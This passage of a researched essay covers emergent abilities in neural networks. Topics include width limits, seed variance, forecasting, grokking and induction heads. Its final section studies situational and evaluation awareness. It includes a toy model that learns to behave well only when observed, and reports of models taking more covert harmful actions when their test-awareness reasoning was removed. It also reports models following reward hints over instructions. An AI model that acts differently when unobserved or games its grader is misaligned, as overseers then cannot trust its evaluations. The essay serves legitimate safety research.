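Their result also implies that a smaller model trained longer to the same loss should have the same abilities. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result for transformers that had to resume a sequence they had seen earlier. Models of different sizes acquired the ability at about the same loss, though in one comparison the smallest model did so at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. The rule can't hold for every ability, because in the OLMo experiments of Huang and colleagues, small models left the shared curve when a task was rare enough. Du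 and colleagues warn that losses on different text collections are not directly comparable.

A loss threshold can correspond to almost any critical width. If the loss at width N is 2.1 + 100/N and an ability appears when the loss falls below 2.2, the critical width is 1,000. If the loss in the infinite-width limit is 2.19 instead of 2.1, the critical width is 10,000. If it is 2.21, no network has the ability, even an infinitely wide one.

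Convergence restricts jumps in the probability itself, but only at large widths. Above a width N₀, networks stay within a tolerance ε of the limit, so the probability can't jump by 2ε or more. For a single question, jumps that large can therefore happen only finitely many times as networks widen.

Below N₀, the probability can jump by any amount. The rare task in the regression example has such a jump. Its loss is already a continuous measure, so choosing a better measure would not remove the jump.

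Depth can create jumps in ability that a theorem about width doesn't cover. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. The paper offers this as a counterexample to the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage.

### Runs that succeed or fail by chance

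Most published curves show a single training run at each size, so a jump between two sizes may partly reflect luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights. The researchers trained the networks on examples of length up to 35 and tested them on length 40.

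At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did poorly. As the networks grew wider or deeper, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A curve with one run per size could look abrupt or steady, depending on the seeds.

An average score can also rise steeply because a larger share of runs succeed. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5% at two model sizes. If the share of successful runs grows from 20% at the smaller size to 80% at the larger, the average rises from 22% to 73%, even though the scores within each group stay the same.

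The split doesn't come from the scoring, because the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found a minimum size below which no run succeeded. A successful group appeared suddenly at two attention heads or three layers, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Networks with a single layer failed on longer sums at every width tested.

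Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues gave an existing model, Qwen2.5, new random weights in its last layers. They trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, one of the exam collections that Du and colleagues used. They ran 80 seeds for each mixture. In the version with 0.5 billion weights:

- With 5% exam questions in the mixture, nearly all runs scored close to zero.
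- With 10%, the runs split into two groups.
- Above 20%, all runs scored around chance or better.

The version with 1.5 billion weights already did so consistently at 10%. The loss on exam questions also showed two groups, while the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. The failed runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this experiment tests format at least as much as knowledge.

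Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in models with ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. On a pattern-repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned the skill earlier on average.

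Such variation is compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem. The output doesn't depend on the random initial weights in the limit, but it can still depend on them at every finite width. For example, suppose that a run acquires a skill if some internal quantity z ends up above zero, and that z is normally distributed across seeds with mean 1 − 100/N and standard deviation 5/√N, so its variance falls as 1/N.

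| Width N | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Share of runs that acquire the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 64 | −0.56 | 0.63 | 18% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 144 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 77% |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The infinite-width limit always has the skill, networks of width 25 almost never do, and networks of width 100 have it about half the time. A team with one run per width would see a jump somewhere in this range, and its location would depend partly on chance.

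The variance of z follows the 1/N law here, but the variance of success and failure does not. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance across seeds is 0.25 at width 100 and about 0.0013 at width 400. It falls by a factor of roughly 185, compared with a factor of 4 under the 1/N law. Near a threshold, a small random difference in an internal quantity can thus determine whether the model succeeds or fails.

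In this example z has only one peak, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that runs formed two groups even in the loss. Such groups could form if training amplifies small early differences between runs. Zhao and colleagues don't connect their results to the theory of wide networks, and nobody seems to have measured how the share of failed runs falls with width under μP. On a second task, counting, average accuracy fell over some range of widths because fewer runs succeeded. They report a single learning rate for that task, so those networks may not have been approaching a feature-learning limit.

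Chance successes in small networks can serve as an early warning. At width 64 in the table, a single run fails to show the skill 82% of the time, but ten runs have an 87% chance of showing it at least once. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast for a larger model needs both the probability that a run succeeds and the performance of successful runs.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

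Whether a jump was unpredictable depends on what the forecaster measured and knew. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion weights without that change.

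Performance that converges as networks get wider can still jump unpredictably along the way. Performance on two tasks can be identical at every width up to 1,000 and completely different at 10,000, even if both eventually converge. Extrapolating from small networks works if they are already wide enough to follow a simple law such as 1/N, where N is the width, but a forecaster who has only small networks can't be sure they are.

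The most direct remedy is to measure more finely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several methods for doing this. One of them, PassUntil, measures with practically unlimited resolution how likely a model is to solve a problem. A model that succeeds 0.08% of the time, or about once in 1,250 attempts, would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, but researchers can track such rates across small models with this method. Finer measurement can't help if the small models' success rate stays flat until the ability appears.

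Another method in the review, rBridge, uses a frontier model's reasoning trace to weight a small model's loss on a task. This suits a developer choosing between training recipes, but it is of little use for an ability that no model has yet, because no frontier model could supply the trace.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the fact that further training on examples of a task often lets a model do the task at a smaller size than it otherwise could. The method measures how the threshold at which the ability appears moves with the number of examples, then extrapolates back to very few examples to estimate when models without this training will acquire the ability. On four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats (units of loss) of the true one. For one set of math problems, three of the model checkpoints had technically passed the threshold already, though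 the paper notes that nobody could have known this without larger models.

An error of 0.1 nats is not always small. In the example where the loss is 2.1 + 100/N, the model reaches a threshold of 2.2 at width 1,000, 2.3 at width 500, and 2.1 at no finite width.

General surveys are less encouraging than these successes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reexamined data and models from earlier studies and found that, more often than not, performance on a task followed no predictable law. Sudden breakthroughs, reversals and the absence of any trend were all common, though the paper acknowledges that better measurement might resolve some of these problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well the best models perform after post-training, the training that follows pretraining, instead of predicting the results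 of individual models.

A forecaster can also look inside the network for a precursor. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A component that attends to the previous token forms before induction appears. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, the time at which this component formed predicted when induction would appear, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. In a second artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, relying on this precursor alone gave a false alarm in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Also requiring an early behavioral sign eliminated the false alarms. The method forecasts when an ability will appear within one training run, not at which model size,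 and it works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

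## Sudden changes during training that look like effects of size

An ability can appear abruptly during training without any change in the network's size, as induction did in Howe's transformers. This is consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem, because even an infinitely wide network can make almost no progress on a skill for much of a run and then acquire it quickly. If larger models also train for longer, people can easily mistake such a jump for an effect of size.

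### A jump that every width shares

Let x be how much of a skill a network has, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and suppose that training changes x according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x).

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to x, and it slows again as x approaches 1. Real networks have a similar property. In a two-layer network, each step changes a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight, so a neuron with weak connections learns slowly. Starting from x = 0.001, the solution is x = 1/(1 + 999e^(−t)):

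| Training time t | Skill x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 96% |

A test that registers the skill only above 50% would not detect it until t = 6.9. This wait is about ln(1/x₀), where x₀ is the starting value. If x₀ were one in a million, the wait would be 13.8, but the rise from 5% to 95% would still take 5.9 units of time, so the curve looks more like a step as the starting value gets smaller.

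If networks of every width follow this equation from the same starting value, they all acquire the skill at the same step. None of them has it at t = 2, and all of them have it at t = 12. The convergence argument is correct about width in this case, but the skill still appears suddenly during training.

Real networks would agree only approximately. Suppose a narrow network starts at 0.0005 instead of 0.001. It reaches 50% about 0.7 units later, so at t = 6.9 it has 33% of the skill while the wide network has 50%. Early and late in the run, the two are almost indistinguishable. A small difference between the networks can therefore look important if someone compares them near the jump.

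Lauditi and colleagues found an abrupt change even in the theory of infinitely wide networks. They studied the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. With random initial weights, these values fill a continuous band. Training adds a signal, but no value leaves the band until the signal passes a threshold. In deep linear networks, μP made both the time of this separation and the growth that followed more uniform across widths. In image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, the separated values changed similarly during training at widths 256 and 2,048.

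That evidence doesn't extend directly to language models, where training reshaped the whole band of singular values, as it did on ImageNet, instead of separating a few from it. A separated singular value does show that a threshold can exist within the limit, but it is not itself a behavior.

### Many jumps in one smooth loss curve

Michaud and colleagues propose that many small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve as models grow. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified problem that the same can happen during a training run.

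In their problem, a two-layer network with m neurons has to learn a sum of features. Each feature is a function of a single direction in input space and has a strength a. Let q be the squared cosine of the angle between a neuron's weights and that direction, so q = 1 means a perfect match. For one choice of function, and as long as q is small,

dq/dt ≈ 8aq², which gives q = 1/(1/q₀ − 8at).

With a = 1 and a starting value q₀ of 0.001, the formula blows up at t = 125. At half that time, q has only doubled to 0.002. It reaches 0.01 at 90% of that time and 0.1 at 99%. The approximation fails as q approaches 1, but the rest of the increase is fast. The loss hardly changes until q increases sharply, then drops by an amount proportional to a². The time before the drop is proportional to 1/a, so networks learn strong features first.

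Now suppose there are many features and the pth has strength 1/p. If the network learns the first feature at time 1, it learns the second at about time 2 and the hundredth at about time 100. After the network learns p features, the remaining ones contribute a loss of about 1/p. Learning feature 100 removes only 0.0001 from a loss of about 0.01, a fall of 1%. The loss curve therefore looks like a smooth 1/t, although the network learns each feature suddenly.

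The proof is difficult because neurons could interfere with each other or all converge on the strongest feature. Ren and colleagues showed that neither happens when the initial weights are small enough. Once one neuron has matched a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, and the other neurons move toward other features. The proof assumes random inputs and features at right angles to each other, which is far from real text. In a simulation with 1,024 features, the individual steps added up to a power law, followed by a plateau whose height depended on the network's width.

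In this model, a network of width m can learn only about m features, apart from logarithmic factors. But any network wide enough to learn a given feature learns it after about the same amount of training. Wider networks have a slight head start, because with more random neurons the best one begins closer to the feature.

### Grokking

Some networks fit their training examples early but do badly on new examples until much later, when their performance suddenly improves. Researchers call this grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to a late departure from the lazy regime. The network first fits the training examples with the features it started with. If those features suit the task badly, the loss on new examples stays high until the features change.

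Their simplest example is a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function of one direction in a D-dimensional space. A fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. If the number of training examples is between these two, a network can fit them right away but can do well on new examples only after it has learned features.

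Increasing the output multiplier α makes a network lazier and lengthens the delay in grokking, while a small enough α eliminates the delay. Changing α alone also eliminated grokking in a network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

Whether a network groks also depends on how well the task matches its starting features. Kumar and colleagues constructed labels that fitted the initial kernel well, moderately badly or very badly. The network's performance on new examples improved immediately when the fit was good. It grokked when the fit was moderately bad, and never generalized from the available data when the fit was very bad.

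This delay doesn't require a narrow network. In the quadratic example, the output depends on the weights only through two averages over neurons, and both averages start at fixed values in a wide network, so an infinitely wide network with the same α should grok too. Kumar and colleagues used 100 neurons in their experiments on modular arithmetic and report the same effect across a wide range of widths. Under the 1/√N scaling, however, α effectively grows as √N, so wider networks would grok later and the infinite-width limit would never grok.

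Researchers still disagree about what role the size of the weights plays in grokking. Earlier theories attributed grokking to shrinking weights, but Kumar and colleagues found examples in which the weights grew and nothing in the training method pushed them to shrink. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considers the causal relationship unclear. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast lazy phase followed by a slow feature-learning phase, and notes that the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which suggests that a developer can avoid the delay by starting the network outside the lazy regime.

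Grokking also requires a limited set of training examples. If every example is new, training and test loss can't diverge. Grokking is therefore most relevant to language models when their training data repeats the same material many times. In Huang and colleagues' OLMo experiments, only larger models that saw the examples frequently went from memorizing modular addition to solving new cases. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether the smaller models lacked the capacity or hadn't trained for long enough.

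### Induction heads

Language models undergo at least one well-documented jump early in ordinary training, when induction heads form. These attention heads raise the probability of B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied their formation in 34 transformers.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. At first, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the later token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gap rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models of many sizes showed the same pattern and ended with about the same gap. For large models,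 this period came 1 to 2% of the way through training.

The change caused a visible bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues note that this is unusual, because an ability such as arithmetic would make only a tiny difference to the average loss.

This is good evidence that models of different sizes can go through the same abrupt change, but the timing is only approximate. Olsson and colleagues measured large models at as few as 15 points during training. Removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence that the heads cause it in large models is mainly correlational. In the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues, larger models learned to repeat patterns somewhat earlier on average. Vyas and colleagues nevertheless list induction heads among the phenomena that a theory of infinitely wide networks might explain.

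### How training length can pass for size

Compute-optimal training gives larger models more data and therefore usually more steps. Suppose a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per weight. A model with 50 million weights then sees 1 billion tokens, and one with 500 million sees 10 billion. If induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens at every size, the small model finishes training before they form, while the large one trains long enough to develop them. On a graph of ability against size, induction would appear between 125 and 250 million weights, even though the small model would also acquire it if training continued.

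To separate the causes, researchers have to vary width at a fixed amount of data and number of steps, then vary the number of steps at a fixed width. The model of Ren and colleagues with strengths 1/p shows what such a test can reveal. These are the features that a network learns, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| | 5 units of training time | 50 units of training time |
|---|---|---|
| Width 10 | Features 1–5 | Features 1–10 |
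| Width 100 | Features 1–5 | Features 1–50 |

In this model, compute-optimal training increases width and training time by the same factor. A developer who follows it would compare the network of width 10 after 5 units with the network of width 100 after 50. The larger network has 45 more features. The other two cells show that longer training alone would have added features 6 to 10 to the small network, while more width alone would have added none. Features 11 to 50 required both more width and more time.

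In a real experiment, researchers should also use the same mixture of data for every model and a parameterization that keeps training comparable across widths. They should test several training lengths, because if training stops near a jump, a slight difference in timing between widths can look like a critical width. The longer runs need fresh data, since repeated examples can cause overfitting. If the learning rate falls toward the end of each run, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run can't replace a complete short run, because it misses the drop in loss that the falling rate causes.

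Published results suggest different causes for different abilities. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally on their tests once they reached the same loss, which fits an explanation based on training progress. Gu and colleagues found that a small model still failed to learn the biographies when trained for 16 times as long, so a lack of steps can't explain that failure. A jump on a graph of ability against size could have either cause.

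### The order of limits

Vyas and colleagues claim consistency across widths only for a fixed training time. Their claim does not cover limits in which training time grows with width, as it does in compute-optimal training. This restriction matters because the infinite-width limit can lack a jump that every finite network makes.

As an illustration, take dx/dt = x(1 − x) again, but let the starting value be 1/√N, where N is the network's width. Such a value could arise from chance. A narrow network's random initial weights happen to favor the skill slightly, while in a wide network the random contributions cancel more completely. The solution is now

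x = 1/(1 + (√N − 1)e^(−t)),

and x reaches one half at about t = ½ ln N.

| Width N | Time of the jump | x at t = 3 | x at t = 6 | x at t = 9 | x at t = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 17% | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 2% | 29% | 89% | 99% |
| 100 million | 9.2 | 0.2% | 4% | 45% | 94% |
| Infinite | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At any fixed time t, x approaches zero as the network widens. The infinitely wide network starts at exactly zero, where dx/dt is also zero, so it never acquires the skill. But every finite network acquires it if training lasts long enough. The limit of x is therefore 0 if we take N to infinity first and 1 if we take t to infinity first.

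If width and training time grow together, the limit of x depends on how fast training time grows relative to width. When training time grows as 0.4 ln N, x approaches 0, and when it grows as 0.6 ln N, x approaches 1. The fixed-time limit would be badly misleading in practice, because making the network 10,000 times as wide delays the jump only from 4.6 to 9.2. A run of 20 units would therefore reach almost complete skill at every finite width in the table. The equation is made up, and nobody has shown that an important ability of language models behaves this way. But the example shows that a correct convergence theorem can describe a limit that lacks a skill all practical networks have.

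The order of limits also affects average loss. In Bordelon and colleagues' theory, one part of the loss shrinks with training time t and another with model size N. Taking N to infinity at a fixed t removes the size term, and taking t to infinity at a fixed N removes the time term. Compute-optimal training balances the main terms, so neither limit describes it.

How many extra steps a larger model should get also depends on the training regime. Suppose the size term falls as N^(−0.6) on the hard task where feature learning improves the time term from t^(−0.4) to t^(−0.57). To keep the two terms in balance, a model ten times as large needs about 32 times as many steps if it is lazy, but only about 11 times as many if it learns features. The transitions that the larger model passes therefore depend partly on how its developers train it.

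### Loss curves that coincide under compute-optimal training

Qiu and colleagues found that, under compute-optimal training, the loss curves of models of different sizes coincide after rescaling. This is evidence for a limit in which model size and training time grow together.

Qiu and colleagues explain the match with a simple formula. Suppose that the avoidable loss is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), where t is the amount of training data and p the number of weights. The best use of compute keeps the two terms in the fixed ratio r = ν/μ at the end of training. Dividing the loss by its final value then gives

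(r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1),

where x is the completed fraction of training. The number of weights has dropped out, so models of every size follow the same curve.

The match between the rescaled curves is sensitive to the amount of training. For their chess models, Qiu and colleagues estimated that the data should grow as p^1.02, roughly in proportion to model size, so a model with eight times as many weights needs about 8.3 times as much data. When they used p^1.2 instead, which gives that model about 12 times as much, the curves separated, even though such a change makes the final losses only slightly worse.

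Larger networks can gain new abilities even when their rescaled loss curves match those of smaller ones. The features that Ren and colleagues describe can produce such a match. If the pth feature has strength 1/p, a network of width m that trains for m units of time has learned xm features after a fraction x of training. Its loss is then about 1/(xm), compared with 1/m at the end. The loss divided by its final value is therefore about 1/x at every width, even though wider networks learn more features.

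A quarter of the way through training, a network of width 100 has learned 25 features and one of width 1,000 has learned 250. Each network's loss is then four times its own final value. At the end, the wider network has 900 features that the narrower one never learns, but the rescaled curves don't show them. To find them, researchers would have to compare the models' behavior on individual tasks.

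### What depth adds

Adding layers can make possible a behavior that no amount of width provides. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer transformers never formed induction heads. The mechanism requires one head to copy information about the preceding token and another, in a later layer, to use it.

They tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that every head could combine information from the current token and the one before it. One-layer transformers then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier in training than before. The ordinary one-layer models evidently lacked a step of computation. Someone comparing a shallow, narrow model with a deep, wide one could easily attribute this effect to width.

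Depth can also change the limit. Li's *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* explains that the limiting network stays random when depth grows in proportion to width. In a linear network of width n, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. The logarithm of the squared length therefore accumulates a variance of about 0.2 in a network with 10 layers of width 100, and the same in one with 100 layers of width 1,000.

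Qiu and colleagues found that increasing the depth of transformers gave similar results to increasing width, so loss curves can remain consistent in practice. Theory does not yet cover the way developers combine these changes. Li notes that compute grows with width, depth, batch size and the number of training steps, but most existing work lets only width and depth go to infinity. Li's analysis of the proportional limit covers a single step of training.

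## Situational awareness as a test case

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. The term does not imply consciousness. It is a hard case for the convergence argument because a model that learned to recognize tests could behave very differently while its average loss barely changed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes situational awareness as a skill that comes in degrees and that researchers can test through behavior.

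Situational awareness has three parts: knowing facts about oneself, recognizing the present situation, and acting on both. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, an alignment researcher, gives the example of GPT-4 inside ChatGPT. The model may know that it is GPT-4, and it may recognize that it is inside a web app, talking to a user in real time. It could know both things without being able to use them to do a task better.

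Situational awareness requires more than knowing facts about language models in general. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) compares a model to an actor with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that a certain actor needs daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realizes that he is that actor. Similarly, a model could know in detail how companies test language models without applying any of it to itself.

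### A rule that only some models can learn

Suppose developers train a model to do X, such as admitting its mistakes, and they are watching in every training example. The rules "do X" and "do X when observed" fit these examples equally well. But a model can learn the second rule only if it can tell when someone is observing it. A small model without this ability can learn only "do X", while a larger one could learn either rule from the same data.

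A small calculation shows how the same training can produce different behavior. Let z be 1 when someone observes the model and 0 otherwise, and let s be the strength with which the model represents z. The model's tendency to do X is

f = b + c·s·z,

where training adjusts b and c, both starting at zero. The target is f = 1, and z is 1 in every training example. With a squared loss, each step changes b in proportion to the remaining error and c in proportion to the error times s, so c is always s times b. Training ends when b(1 + s²) = 1. For an unobserved model, f is then just b, or 1/(1 + s²).

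| Strength s of the "observed" feature | f when observed | f when unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly. If s rose smoothly with width and levelled off at 2, the networks would converge to a limit, as Yang and Hu's theorem requires, and the infinite-width network would mostly stop doing X when nobody was watching. A narrow network with s = 0.5 would show little sign of this.

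One reply is that a model's having a capacity doesn't show that training will lead the model to use it. The calculation also supports this reply. If the model already does X before this training begins, so that b = 1, there is no error to correct and c stays at zero, however large s is. Developers can also add examples with z = 0 in which they still reward X. Then only b = 1 and c = 0 fits all the data, which rules out "do X when observed". But these examples work only if the model classifies them as unobserved, which gets harder to arrange as models get better at detecting tests.

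### Whether training makes use of the capacity

Berglund and colleagues tested a simple version of the argument with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small, specialized data set) on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. A control model got the same data without the Pangolin descriptions. Both models then went through reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. The prompt asked for a film review by Pangolin but did not mention German. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone plus 10 points for answering in German.

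The control model learned to write positive reviews, levelled off at a reward of 0.94, and never discovered the bonus for German. The other model answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps and reached a reward of 9.16. The researchers repeated this over 50 combinations of random seeds. Both models had the same size, reward and training method, so a single additional fact determined which behavior training selected.

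This is good evidence for half of the argument. The evidence for the other half is weaker, because answering in German earned about ten times as much reward, whereas "do X" and "do X when observed" earn the same. After RL, the model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. The model's knowledge about Pangolin had led it to the behavior, and training then reinforced a broader habit that no longer depended on that knowledge.

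Newer models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, provide evidence that their behavior depends on whether they think they are being observed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A model took more covert harmful actions when the researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. Hobbhahn notes that the effect was clear but far from total, and the researchers don't fully know why.

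RL may also train models to track what their grader rewards. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that as RL on capabilities went on, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. In that setting, following the hints earns more reward than following the instructions, so training favors it.

In other experiments, models that could recognize tests did not use the ability this way. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests under different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If they were behaving better because they were observed, we would expect compliance to be lowest with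 the grader. The models that were best at recognizing tests also changed their behavior least when the description changed, and differences in size did not explain the relationship. So the reply holds for many current models, at least with cues this explicit, and whether a model acts on the ability seems to depend on what its training rewarded.

### Measurements across model sizes

Early work measured ingredients of situational awareness, since the models of the time had little of the whole. Berglund and colleagues asked whether a model could act on a description that it had read only in training. After fine-tuning on the descriptions of seven chatbots, it had to answer as a given chatbot would, with no description or example in the prompt. GPT-3 failed when the training data repeated one sentence per chatbot. When the data contained 300 paraphrases of each description, it succeeded 17% of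 the time, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. Adding demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks helped further. These are the results with both for the four sizes of GPT-3:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Average of seven tasks | Repeat a fixed phrase | Give a country's calling code | Give the opposite of a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
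| Curie | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Davinci | 37% | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The average rises steadily, but on two of the tasks scores go from 0% to 40% between Babbage and Curie. The scoring was pass or fail, so we can't tell from these figures whether the underlying probabilities also jumped. Larger models did not do better on every task. LLaMA-7B scored 51% on opposites and LLaMA-13B scored 31%, though their averages were almost the same (22% and 23%).

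Even the smallest GPT-3 models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them. Some of that gap is unrelated to self-knowledge, because small models were worse at the tasks even when the prompt contained the description.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Evans and others released in 2024, tests the parts more directly. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Some ask for facts, such as when the model was released. Others require the model to tell its own writing from a person's, or to recognize which stage of development a prompt comes from. One task gives separate instructions for humans and AI systems, so the model must know which it is to follow the right ones. Evans says that base models, which have had only pretraining, generally scored much worse than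 models fine-tuned with human feedback.

Later work focused on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that it grows as a power law in model size, based on models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. They used linear probes, which look for a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of input. To find the direction, they averaged the activations on 203 test-like prompts and on 203 matching prompts that resembled ordinary use, then subtracted one average from the other. They then scored 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset along this direction.

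They measured the probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each model they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, and this distance tended to grow with model size.

The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper draws a smoothed trend line but reports neither an exponent nor a measure of fit. Every model family in the main analysis except Google's Gemma-3 contributed only one or two sizes. Larger models also have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them more chances at a high score. Most seriously, Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing earlier work that had found benchmark questions in their training data.

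In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added Qwen back and tested more model sizes per family, using the same kind of probe and the same 400 questions. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Family | Weights (billions) | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
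| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 48% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 62% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 51% |

In Gemma 2, both measures fall as the model grows. In Qwen 2.5, the probe does best on two small models whose answers are no better than chance. The strongest probe result, 0.873, comes from a Llama model with only 1 billion weights, whose answers are also near chance. Manek's checks found no sign that the models had memorized the test questions, though they may have become generally familiar with AI testing.

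The layers where the probe worked best did change with model size. They were usually the last layers in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, but the first few in Qwen's 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Manek suggests that larger models may pick up the overall context of a prompt earlier in their processing, but warns that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

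The largest of these comparisons found a weak upward trend. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and real use. Models with up to 2 billion weights performed near chance. Across all sizes, the AUROC rose by about 0.07 with each tenfold increase in weights, and the best model reached 0.714, below the 0.819 that an earlier study reported for humans. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. On the same trend, a model would have to be roughly 5 to 270 times as large to get the same gain.

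Even these scores overstate what the models recognize, because tests tend to look different from ordinary chats. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, the best AUROC was 0.622. One Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, apparently because it had been recognizing the benchmark format. Rewording the questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset cut the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe of its internal signals, trained on the original wording, still had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

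The rise is gradual and weak across many models and irregular within families, which doesn't look like a sudden appearance at some critical size. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which compared 18 models with three groups of people, likewise reports that some functions of self-awareness don't rise in step with a model's overall score. But none of these studies varies width alone, so they can neither confirm nor refute a claim about width.

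### Training at a fixed size

The clearest rise occurred during a single RL run that was part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on the run in September 2025, and OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives more detail. Over the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run itself rewarded performance on capabilities, included no alignment tests, and came before any safety training.

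Since the network's size never changed, width can't explain the increase. Longer chains of thought don't seem to explain it either. In one test about falsifying logs, reasoning about oversight and rewards increased steadily while the chains of thought stayed about the same length. That description suggests a gradual rise, but the two headline figures alone would fit a jump equally well.

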